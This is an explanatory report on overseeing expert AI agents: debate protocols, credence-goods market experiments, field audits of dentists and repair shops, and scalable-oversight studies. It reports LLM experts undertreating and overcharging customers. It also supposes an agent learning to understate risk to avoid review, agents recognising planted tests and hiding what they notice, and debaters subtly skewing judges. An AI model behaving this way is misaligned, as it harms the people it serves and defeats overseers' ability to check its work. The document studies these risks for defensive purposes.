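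*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that when developers use debates to train a model, the judge's random mistakes should average out and only systematic ones are a concern. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the debaters would give at most d wrong answers before they had learned enough. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of wrong answers proportional to k × d. If d is 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to something like 200 wrong answers. The debaters learn only whether the judge accepted the argument. A learner who is instead told the right answer each time, with a few errors mixed in, does much better, and in the long run is wrong only about as often as its teacher.

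Lechner and colleagues built these cases to be difficult, so they don't show how much harm a wrong verdict does in ordinary training. But wrong verdicts can do harm even when nobody maliciously chooses which ones go wrong. In one case, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however many questions they face. If some verdicts are wrong, at moments drawn at random in advance, the debaters give on average at least one and a half wrong answers for each wrong verdict.

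Systematic mistakes are still the greater danger, because a debater can learn to exploit them. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk (cited in Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with a debater who deliberately played on a bias, and very few noticed.

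### What a debater can do without lying

A debate can lead a judge to the correct verdict and also influence the judge's other beliefs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins with true evidence. But the debater picks, from many true facts about the bridge, the ones that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

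In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, a debater reports a probability at each step and shifts every report slightly in one direction. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge and hardly affects who wins, but over many steps the judge's record can reveal a lot about the hidden subject. A hospital, for example, could use debate to establish correctly that a dosing plan is safe and still end up with an unjustified preference for one manufacturer's drug. Holland and colleagues suggest also letting the opponent challenge the average shift over a series of steps. Over 100 steps, the opponent can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single step. This check requires more work from the verifier and catches only shifts in a constant direction.

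### Steps that belong to different fields

An opponent with the same breadth as the agent seems most useful when the principal can consult specialists who each cover part of the agent's knowledge. Suppose the opponent, Bob, disputes the plan's assumption that drug clearance stays constant for three days. A pharmacologist can judge that assumption without reading the rest of the plan. The hospital then needs only the right specialist for each disputed step, rather than someone who understands everything.

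But someone has to know which specialist to ask. Alice could describe the same step as "pool the samples from the last three days", which sounds like routine statistics, and a statistician might well approve it. Bob can ask for a pharmacologist instead, but then the hospital's managers have to decide which specialist should judge the step. They could send each disputed step to all three specialists and ask whether it involves their field. That takes more of the specialists' time, and one who misjudges the limits of their own competence could still approve a bad step or reject a good one.

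Someone also has to judge whether the smaller claims together establish the larger one. In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the smaller claims, and people must be able to verify that the rule is valid. For the dosing plan, the three-day window shows that the plan can be unsafe even if the drug model, the statistics and the software are each correct, so the obvious rule, that the plan is safe if all three are correct, is false.

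Bob can refute it with one case, a patient whose kidneys fail on Wednesday. The pharmacologist confirms that this happens, and the statistician confirms that the method would still use Monday's blood sample on Thursday. Neither has to learn the other's field. In effect, Bob starts the conversation a human team would have had while doing the work. If he doesn't think of such a case, the hospital learns only that another agent looked for a problem and found none.

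When nobody else has done comparable work, a debate can narrow a disagreement to one small step that the judge still can't settle. Suppose the plan depends on whether one gene slows clearance when another is present, and no pharmacologist knows. A laboratory might measure it, and if the disputed step were part of a theorem, a computer could check a formal proof. Otherwise the judge has to guess. A dishonest Alice then has a reason to hide her mistakes in such steps, and a dishonest Bob has a reason to dispute even correct ones. The hospital could rule that Alice loses whenever nobody can judge the disputed step. This rule would protect the hospital from false claims of this kind, but would also force it to reject any correct plan that relies on something people don't yet know.

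## Laboratory markets in which the expert can cheat

The theory of debate mostly assumes that each side argues as well as it can, and the garage models assume that experts care only about money, but real people may do neither. To find out, economists have set up small laboratory markets for expert services, paid the participants according to their results, and counted how often the experts cheat. Recently they have also had AI systems play the experts, and sometimes the customers.

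### One hidden fact

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter recruited 936 students for an experiment based on the garage model. As in the earlier example, a solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and each side got 1.6 if they didn't trade. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers, and earned 14 euros on average.

The experiment switched four features on or off, in all 16 combinations:

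- Liability made it impossible for a seller to undertreat.
- An observable service forced the seller to charge the price of the treatment actually supplied.
- Reputation let customers recognise a seller and remember their own dealings with that seller, but not how other customers had fared.
- Competition let customers compare four price lists and choose a seller, instead of meeting one at random.

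Everyone in this market knows the costs, the possible treatments and the odds. The seller's only advantage is knowing whether the customer's problem is big or small. This makes the experiment a good test of how people respond to incentives and how far they trust someone who has a reason to cheat them. But sellers never explain a diagnosis, and customers never have to follow an argument or notice that two parts of a plan conflict, so a pharmacologist would do no better in this market than a hospital manager.

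### Liability worked and an observable service didn't

In theory, this market collapses without rules, and either liability or an observable service is enough to make it work perfectly. The laboratory results without competition or reputation differed greatly from these predictions. Undertreatment rates here are shares of the customers who needed the expensive treatment, and overcharging rates are shares of those who needed and got the cheap one.

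| Rules | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Observable service | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | impossible | impossible | 81% |

With no rules, the market did better than theory predicts, because some sellers were honest. About a quarter of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though cheating would have paid better. Customers also traded more than was good for them, earning 1.00 per round on average when they could have had 1.6 by not trading. They learned from bad experiences, but slowly. After a treatment that worked, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

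Liability helped about as much as theory predicts. Customers paid more for treatment (7.77 on average instead of 7.08) but earned more than twice as much. However, the rules of the game enforced liability perfectly by making it impossible for sellers to undertreat. A real law that catches only some failures would presumably achieve less.

The failure of the observable service is more surprising. In theory, sellers choose equal mark-ups to show that they have no reason to cheat, but only about 4% of price lists had equal mark-ups. The most common price list was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which looks fair because an honest seller and the customer would each earn 3 on average. But sellers made a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to undertreat, and many did.

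Equal mark-ups didn't guarantee honesty either. Sellers who charged 4 and 8 earned 2 from either treatment, yet they gave the expensive one to 38% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think envy may explain this. The cheap treatment would have left the customer with 6, three times what the seller earned, while the expensive one left both with 2. A seller who disliked earning less than the customer could therefore choose the expensive treatment without losing any money. There were few such price lists, so the 38% is a rough figure. In a companion study, though, only a minority of sellers behaved as if they cared only about their own money.

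This weakens the advice that a principal should look for an expert with nothing to gain from cheating, because some of these sellers had nothing to gain and still didn't do the right thing.

### Reputation and price competition

Customers trusted sellers more when they could recognise them, but the sellers did not become more honest. With no other rules, trade rose from 45% to 63%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of the customers who needed the expensive treatment. One reason may be that a bad seller is hard to spot. Half of all customers have a small problem that the cheap treatment solves, so a seller who gives everyone the cheap treatment still satisfies half of them.

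Competition lowered prices by about 2. With liability, 99% of customers traded, and their earnings more than doubled again. Without liability or an observable service, more customers traded than before, but undertreatment reached 73% and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Markets with an observable service did somewhat better once customers could compare price lists, achieving 34% of the possible gains, or 46% if customers could also recognise sellers.

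*Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) tested whether price competition prevents sellers from building a reputation for good work. The experiment used the same costs and values, without liability or an observable service, and let customers choose among sellers they could recognise. Sellers set their own prices in half of the markets, while prices in the rest were fixed at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds. In those rounds, sellers who set their own prices undertreated about 61% of customers with big problems, compared with about 28% where prices were fixed.

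Sellers with fixed prices could win customers only by treating them well, and customers who had been cheated tended not to come back. Sellers who set their own prices could win them back with a discount. On average, these sellers asked 7.30 for the expensive treatment before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards. Prices were falling anyway, so the drop isn't entirely due to bad reputations. Still, cheated customers returned to the same seller more often than they did when prices were fixed. Lower prices also meant that sellers had less to lose if a customer left.

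Mimra and colleagues also tested a public record, in which customers could see how each seller had treated every customer, much like online reviews. When prices were fixed at 4 and 8, sellers overcharged 41% of the time with a public record, compared with 71% when customers knew only how they themselves had been treated. This difference disappeared when prices were fixed at 3 and 7. When sellers set their own prices, a public record did not reduce cheating, and overcharging was, if anything, more common.

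Sellers also stayed honest only while a good reputation was worth having. From round 10, the fixed price of the expensive treatment fell to 3, half of what it cost to provide. Undertreatment became widespread in round 9, when honest treatment was still profitable but sellers no longer had a reason to protect their reputations.

### Second opinions and partial knowledge

In the markets described so far, a customer who chooses a seller must accept that seller's treatment. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, let customers pay to consult another expert in a market where experts could profit from overtreatment. Allowing second opinions significantly reduced overtreatment. Making a second opinion cheaper led more customers to get one but didn't reduce overtreatment further. The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap, because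 otherwise customers spent as much on searching as they saved on unnecessary treatment.

The result suggests that experts behave better when they know that a customer could go elsewhere, even if most don't. This is encouraging for a principal without a domain peer, because the customers in the experiment had no expertise. But their comparison was easy, since anyone can see that two experts disagree when one recommends the expensive treatment and the other the cheap one. Two AI agents' dosing plans for the same hospital might differ in a hundred places, and the managers would have to work out which differences mattered.

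Customers may also know a little themselves, perhaps from a search engine or an AI system. Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2016), in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, gave customers an unreliable hint about how serious their problem was. Overall, more customers got the right treatment, but experts more often cheated those at high risk of a serious problem, perhaps because customers who already fear a serious problem are easier to persuade.

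The sellers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's experiment always knew what was wrong. Liability might have worked less well if they hadn't, because the expensive treatment is the safest choice for an expert who must solve a problem but isn't sure what it is. Experts may be unsure because they haven't looked carefully. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts* (Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, 2019) reproduced this situation with 244 participants, in markets where finding out what the customer needed took effort that the customer couldn't see.

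In Baumann and Rasch's model, better diagnosis may help less than expected because experts who get better at recognising minor problems may also dishonestly recommend major treatments more often.

### AI experts and their customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, repeated the experiment with an AI system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the expert. The costs and values were the same, but each market lasted only one round, so reputation played no part. Four experts competed for four customers.

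When Claude also played the customers, all of them approached an expert if the experts were liable, and none did otherwise. They had good reason to stay away, because experts that Erlei told to maximise their own payoff undertreated and overcharged whenever the rules allowed, and those with no stated goal also cheated much of the time. Experts told to maximise the total payoff of both sides were mostly honest, but the customers couldn't see this instruction and still stayed away.

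Human customers were more trusting, especially of human experts. With no rules, 66% approached a human expert, while between 44% and 50% approached an AI expert instructed to maximise its owner's payoff. With liability, the figure was 77% or 78% for both kinds of expert. The customers' caution about AI was justified, because the AI undertreated everyone with a big problem when it wasn't liable, whereas about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one customer. Total earnings were 61% of the maximum in the human market and about 38% in the AI market, which is not far above the 27% they would have been if no customer had approached an expert.

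The AI experts were told to be selfish while the humans were free to be kind, so these figures don't show that AI experts are less honest than people in general. The experts' earnings show why a business might give such orders. With no rules, four human experts earned a total of 3.2, while four AI experts earned a total of 5.2 to 10, depending on what data Erlei had given them about earlier markets.

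One of these versions shows that an expert can mistreat customers even when its mark-ups are equal. Erlei showed the AI 300 choices that human customers had made in earlier markets. When the service was observable, the AI then charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and 67% of customers approached it, the same share as approached human experts. It gave all of them the cheap treatment, even though the right one would have earned it just as much, so half of them paid without getting their problem solved. Students who charged the same prices had often overtreated their customers, which at least solved the problem.

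### Choosing and disclosing the AI's objective

Erlei then let human experts decide whether to set prices and choose treatments themselves or leave both to the AI. A large majority used the AI, and even more did so when they could choose its objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own payoff and maximising the total payoff, while 20% chose fairness between expert and customer as the only objective.

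A further 610 people then played the customers. They could always see which experts had delegated to the AI, but only some of them could see its objective. With no other rules, these were the results:

| The AI's objective | Could customers see it? | Customers who approached an expert | Earnings per customer | Earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
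| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's own payoff | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Experts earned most when the AI was selfish and customers didn't know it. These customers would have earned more by staying out of the market. When experts chose the AI's objective and customers could see it, the selfish AI's share of customers fell from 53% to 11%, and the share going to the AI that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

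This happened even though the selfish AI was cheaper. It charged 5 and gave everyone the cheap treatment, so its customers could expect to earn nothing on average. The AI that maximised the total payoff charged up to 8, but it would solve a big problem, because the expensive treatment then produces 10 at a cost of 6, a gain of 4, while the cheap treatment wastes 2. That leaves the customer with at least 2. This AI might still overcharge, because overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, but the customer can see the higher price in advance. In effect, knowing the AI's objective substituted for liability. Where experts were already liable, disclosing the objective made no significant difference to the market's total earnings.

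In the laboratory, customers were guaranteed to see the instruction the AI had really received. In an ordinary market, a supplier could advertise an AI instructed to care about its customers and sell one instructed to be selfish. Erlei expects that without regulation, customers would mostly not believe such advertising. An inspector could compare the advertised instruction with the real one without knowing any medicine, so this kind of check might still be possible when the principal can find no one who matches the AI's knowledge of the field.

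But a true instruction doesn't guarantee that the AI follows it. In the markets without human players, when Claude was instructed to care only about fairness and the service was observable, it undertreated about half of the customers with big problems. Erlei could see this because the right treatment was known in every case.

Customers in the experiment could also work out what a well-meaning expert would do, since there were only two treatments and the expert always knew which was right. A hospital learns much less from knowing its agent's objective, because an agent that wanted the best for every patient could still wrongly assume that a patient's kidney function had stayed the same for several days.

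### When AI agents do the buying

If customers also delegate to AI agents, those agents have to decide which expert to trust. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. They found that the AI customers looked at how high the prices were but overlooked the incentives those prices gave the expert.

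The clearest example comes from single-round markets with an observable service. Experts with no stated goal charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 2 and 1 respectively. Because the cheap treatment is more profitable, customers should expect undertreatment and average earnings of 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet every AI customer accepted. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, which are equal mark-ups. In theory, customers should then expect honest treatment and average earnings of 3, but none accepted. These experts also intended to cheat, so the customers were right to refuse, but they seem to have refused because of the high price, not because the mark-ups made them suspicious.

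Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all the AI customers entered the market. Selfish experts kept undertreating almost everyone with a big problem, and customers kept coming back as long as the price was low. Being able to recognise the experts didn't reliably help customers. When the experts were selfish, groups of customers who could recognise them earned a total of 55, compared with 160 for groups who couldn't and about 102 for staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from 103 to 184.

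The experts' instructions mattered far more. When experts could set their own prices and customers couldn't observe the service, competing human sellers in the 2011 experiment undertreated 64% to 73% of customers with big problems. GPT-5.1 undertreated at least 87% of them when told to be selfish or given no goal, and no more than about 6% when told to consider the customer's payoff. But experts told to maximise the total payoff charged so little that they lost money, which no real supplier could keep up.

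Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer agent may be better at working out what a price list rewards. The calculation takes two subtractions, and GPT-5.1 had correctly answered questions about the rules before it played. A hospital that lets an agent choose its suppliers could first test it for this weakness on similar price lists, for which the managers can work out the right choice themselves.

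## Field audits of doctors, mechanics and other experts

In a *field audit*, researchers send a test customer to working experts who believe that the customer is real. Unlike students in a laboratory experiment, these experts don't know that they are being watched. The researchers already know what the customer needs, so they can compare that with what each expert recommends or charges. They can also change one detail, such as the customer's clothes, and see whether the advice changes.

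### One patient and 180 dentists

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay between two teeth. The decay had not gone through the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a patch. Four dentists helping the researchers independently checked him and his X-ray, and all agreed that he needed no treatment. He took the same X-ray to every appointment and said that a dental hygienist had suggested a check-up.

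Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their recommendations ranged from one to six fillings and covered 13 different teeth. The average estimate was 535 francs.

The patient dressed as a student for half of the visits and wore an expensive suit and watch for the rest. In half of each group, he also mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, and was waiting for a reply. These are the shares of dentists who recommended a filling:

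| | Didn't mention the website | Mentioned the website |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed as a student | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Expensive suit and watch | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

Some dentists may have made an honest mistake, although Gottschalk and colleagues chose an easy case to make that unlikely. But mistakes alone wouldn't explain why the well-dressed patient got fewer unnecessary recommendations when he didn't mention the website.

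Mentioning the website made no significant difference, although the option of a second opinion had reduced overtreatment in the laboratory. This is perhaps because laboratory customers could switch to the second expert, while the dentists on the website only gave advice. The Zurich dentists may also have felt able to defend a filling even if the dentists on the website disagreed.

Dentists with free time recommended more fillings. Those who overtreated could offer an appointment in about 6 working days on average, and the others in about 10. This fits Emons's argument that experts with spare capacity have more reason to find extra work. Another possible explanation is that bad dentists have fewer patients.

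Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for when a second visit is worth paying for. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of needing a filling, and dentists recommend one to everybody who needs it and to 28% of those who don't. A patient who gets this recommendation has a 47% chance of needing the filling. A second dentist would prevent an unnecessary filling in 38% of these cases, saving about 200 francs on average, which is more than the roughly 93 francs the visit costs. The formula assumes the two dentists' mistakes are independent. But this patient's X-ray showed a harmless shadow under an old filling, and if both dentists mistook it for decay, the second visit would save nothing.

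### Laptops, cars and taxis

Researchers can open a machine after a test customer has had it repaired. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in their survey *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe an audit in which they and a colleague disabled a memory module in identical laptops and took them to 61 repair shops in Austria. Some customers only asked for a bill, while others said they needed it for their insurance. The average price was 129 euros when the customer mentioned insurance and 70 euros otherwise.

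Technicians at the researchers' university then inspected the laptops. They traced about a third of the increase to unnecessary repairs, which only the insured customers received. The rest came from shops billing for about half an hour of extra work they probably hadn't done. The researchers couldn't have told overtreatment from overcharging by looking at the prices alone.

The economist Henry Schneider audited garages using a car with a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics did unnecessary repairs in about 30% of the 91 visits and missed at least one planted fault in about 80%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report instead that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary, perhaps because they count repairs rather than visits. The missed faults look more like carelessness or incompetence than greed, since a garage can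 charge for fixing a real fault.

Schneider sometimes filled the car with moving boxes and told mechanics he was leaving town. Other times he said he lived nearby and wanted a regular garage. In the second case, mechanics charged about $38 for the diagnosis instead of $60, but they didn't diagnose the car any better or recommend different repairs.

In Athens, researchers took 348 taxi rides in groups of three. The passengers in each group carried GPS recorders and left the same taxi stand for the same destination, one after another. One gave the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Drivers took longer detours with the two who said they didn't know the city than with the apparent local. They overcharged 23% of the English speakers and 6% of the Greek speakers, who were more likely to know the tariff.

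The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three rides, so they didn't need to know the best route through Athens. A principal without a domain peer can make the same kind of comparison, but it detects only differences in treatment. If all three drivers had taken the same detour, the researchers would have measured none.

### Why ratings helped and a customer's own diagnosis didn't

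A customer who knows a little might be harder to cheat. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this with laptops whose memory modules they had pushed slightly out of their slots. Such a laptop beeps and won't start, and a website that explains the beeps suggests a memory problem first and a main board problem second. The customers emailed shops in five German cities before dropping off the laptops, and the researchers varied the message:

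| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or price | €38 |
| The memory is probably the problem (correct) | €45 |
| The main board is probably the problem (wrong) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The customer's correct guess didn't lower the price, although the price could have fallen. When the customer suggested nothing, 42% of shops charged more than the usual diagnosis fee for a repair that took almost no work beyond the diagnosis. Kerschbamer and colleagues think the guess was too vague to help. A customer who suspects the memory is faulty still doesn't know whether the shop has to replace a module or just push it back in.

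The wrong guess probably gave dishonest shops an excuse to charge for a bigger repair. It shouldn't have taken honest shops much longer, since 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said a wrong guess would add little or nothing to the work. Because customers can't tell whether their guess is right, they do better on average if they don't share it.

Some knowledge does help. Gottschalk and colleagues cite audits in Chinese hospitals, where test patients described flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them, but to only 39% of those who showed they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. This knowledge applied to almost anyone with the same complaint, unlike a guess about one laptop, so a doctor couldn't easily say that this patient was different. A hospital manager might similarly get more from one firm rule, such as that every dose must be based on a same-day kidney test,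 than from an amateur opinion about a particular plan, though a competent person would have to supply the rule.

Online ratings were more useful. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of faulty laptop to 58 shops in Berlin, and all of them repaired it. Shops with above-average ratings charged €43 on average and the others €60, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This is surprising, because customers who are overcharged usually don't know it. Reviewers based their ratings mostly on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked. Shops that did well on these apparently also cheated less where customers couldn't tell, perhaps because they cared about their reputation.

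The reviews had to be genuine, though. The review site Yelp uses software to recommend reviews it considers reliable. Positive reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower prices, while those it didn't recommend were associated with higher prices, as one would expect if some dishonest shops were writing their own reviews.

Ratings of an AI agent may be less informative than ratings of a repair shop. A shop's friendliness and honest billing may both come from the owner's character or business plan, but a developer can make an agent pleasant in every field without making it more accurate in any. Someone would therefore have to check separately whether agents with higher ratings do better work.

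### Banks that calculated their own risk

Regulators sometimes rely on an expert's own calculations. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under an international agreement introduced in 2007, German banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. For each borrower, the bank estimated the probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed.

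Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Only 45 of them chose model-based regulation, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years.

The banks still underestimated their risk. Behn and colleagues found this out without having to understand the models:

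- They compared the estimates with actual defaults. Using the real default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.
- They compared different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so one bank's estimate might already determine its capital while another's didn't. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower.
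- They looked at interest rates. Banks charged at least as much interest on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

The comparison of banks' estimates for the same firm matters most, because a financial crisis began soon after the reform and could have made honest estimates look too low. The crisis wouldn't explain why two banks judged the same firm differently depending on the rules. Banks short of capital, which had the most to gain from low estimates, also reported lower risks.

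The banks' underestimates were worse for new loans, which Behn and colleagues compare to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The researchers don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, and the banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed.

An AI agent could develop the same bias without anyone intending it. Suppose a hospital skips its review whenever the agent rates a plan as low-risk, and the developer then trains the agent using a reward for plans that go through quickly. The agent may learn to report lower risks. The hospital could test for this by asking for risk estimates on similar plans and telling the agent in half of the cases that its estimate will decide whether there is a review. Lower estimates in those cases would reveal the bias, even if nobody knew the true risk.

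### Who decides what the right answer is

The researchers in the dental audit needed four dentists to agree on the right answer, but they could then use that answer 180 times. When an outside domain peer's time is scarce, a principal can likewise make good use of it by building a test with the peer's help and reusing the test after the peer has left.

A field audit can also help when the expertise needed is split among several people. A pharmacologist, a statistician and a software engineer could spend a week inventing a patient whose kidneys suddenly fail and agreeing on what a safe dosing plan would be the next day. The hospital could then test every new version of the agent on that case. But the specialists first have to think of the combination of fields to test, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of fields. An agent that works in 50 fields can combine them in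 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

The laptop audits needed less expertise because the researchers had made the fault themselves. An engineer who can't follow a million-line program could still remove one safety check from it and ask the agent to review the result. If the agent finds the missing check, that is evidence of skill. But if it reports a different fault, the engineer may not know whether this is a false alarm or a real error in the original program.

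A tester can also invent the data. For example, a statistician could choose a rule for how quickly patients clear a drug, simulate their blood samples and ask the agent to work out the rule. Success would show that the agent can discover rules people have thought of, but not that its model of real patients is right. When there is no peer, the principal can still wait for outcomes, as with loan defaults, or compare answers that ought to match, as with the taxi rides.

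### Planting tests in an AI agent's work

A hospital could mix invented patients with known answers into the real cases it gives an agent. If the agent handled 300 of them without a mistake, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of such cases. The hospital would learn much less about other cases. Auditors choose problems with clear answers, so the Zurich result measures overtreatment of one mild patch of decay, not overtreatment in dentistry generally. Experts may well do worse when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) found in a laboratory experiment that sellers with less precise diagnoses provided the appropriate service less often.

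An agent is easier than a dentist to audit for undertreatment. Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't test dentists for it, because they would have had to leave a real patient without necessary care. With an agent, auditors can describe an invented patient in any amount of danger without putting anyone at risk.

Tests are harder to keep secret from a single agent than from many human experts. Each Zurich dentist saw the test patient only once, and the researchers kept changing the date on his X-ray and sent him for regular dental cleaning to keep his story believable. A single agent may see every test, and its developer may have trained it on similar ones. If the agent fails 10% of its ordinary cases, but recognises 80% of the tests and gets all of those right, it will fail only 2% of the tests. Adding more tests of the same kind would measure that 2% more precisely, but it would still understate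 how often the agent fails ordinary cases.

The hospital can check how recognisable its tests are by asking the agent, or another AI system, to tell them apart from real cases. If either system does better than chance, the hospital should suspect that its results are too favourable. Failure by both is only mildly reassuring, because the agent might hide what it has noticed or react to clues it doesn't report.

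A better disguise is to use a real job that a specialist has already done but not published. The agent would receive it like any other job, with the usual untidy records. But a very capable agent might still notice that a human could do the job, and take more care with it.

Testers can avoid giving this clue by building a hard problem backwards from its answer. For example, they could multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Few problems in medicine or law can be built this way.

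## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge a stronger AI

Researchers who study oversight use questions that some people can already answer, so that they can check whether an overseer got them right. They have less knowledgeable people or weaker AI models judge a stronger AI system's arguments about these questions, then score the judges against the known answers. The judge stands in for a person who relies on an expert agent and has no comparable expert to consult.

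### Judges who know too little

These experiments work best with questions that a judge can't look up. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists. Skilled people from other fields mostly failed to answer them even with web access, while specialists in the right field did much better.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether an unreliable AI model could make up for its supervisors' missing knowledge. They used Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal, in which the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than the experts who check the result, though here answer keys replaced the experts. On exam questions from many subjects, people working alone got 57% right, and the model alone got between 57% and 66%, depending on the prompt.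 People who could question the model got 75% right, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The model alone did at most slightly better than the people alone, so the gain probably came from combining what each knew.

The participants found some methods that need no expertise: they asked the model to define terms before asking for an answer, and asked about each option in a fresh conversation to expose contradictions. But they saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. A hospital with no comparable expert in the field couldn't do that. The results also come from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who did better alone than the model did. When these four together were as confident as the scale allowed, they were right only 81% of the time.

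### A hidden story and a missing skill

Two 2024 studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In both, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters and consultants could read. These AI systems could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. The right answers came from earlier readers who had unlimited time and all agreed. People got 60% of the questions right unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. AI judges got 48%, 54% and 76%. The judges lacked only the text, and debate brought people close to the 89% that readers with the text achieve.

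Khan and colleagues also had the AI systems write several arguments and use the most persuasive one. This made AI judges more accurate after debate and less accurate after consultancy, which fits the idea that a true claim is easier to defend against an opponent than a false one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions with answer keys, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but gave little or no improvement when the judge had the same information and was a weaker model.

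If an agent cites Wednesday's kidney test, the hospital's managers can look it up, just as Khan's judges could rely on a confirmed quotation. But they may have nothing to look up if two agents disagree about how failing kidneys affect the body's clearance of a drug.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal found that when a judge has all the information, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

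### Ten unfamiliar topics

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a test of debate on people who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable.

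Across five experiments, 507 people chose which of two statements they believed, read or took part in an exchange about them, and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for different statements, making three short arguments each. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, and no specialist checked either. The participants knew little about the topics and were told not to look anything up. This put them at a large disadvantage during the experiment, but a web search would probably have closed much of the gap, unlike the one in GPQA.

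Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% partly because the false statements were plausible and about half the participants had a mistaken general belief about the topic. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. As the two groups started at different levels, it helps to see who changed their minds:

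| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

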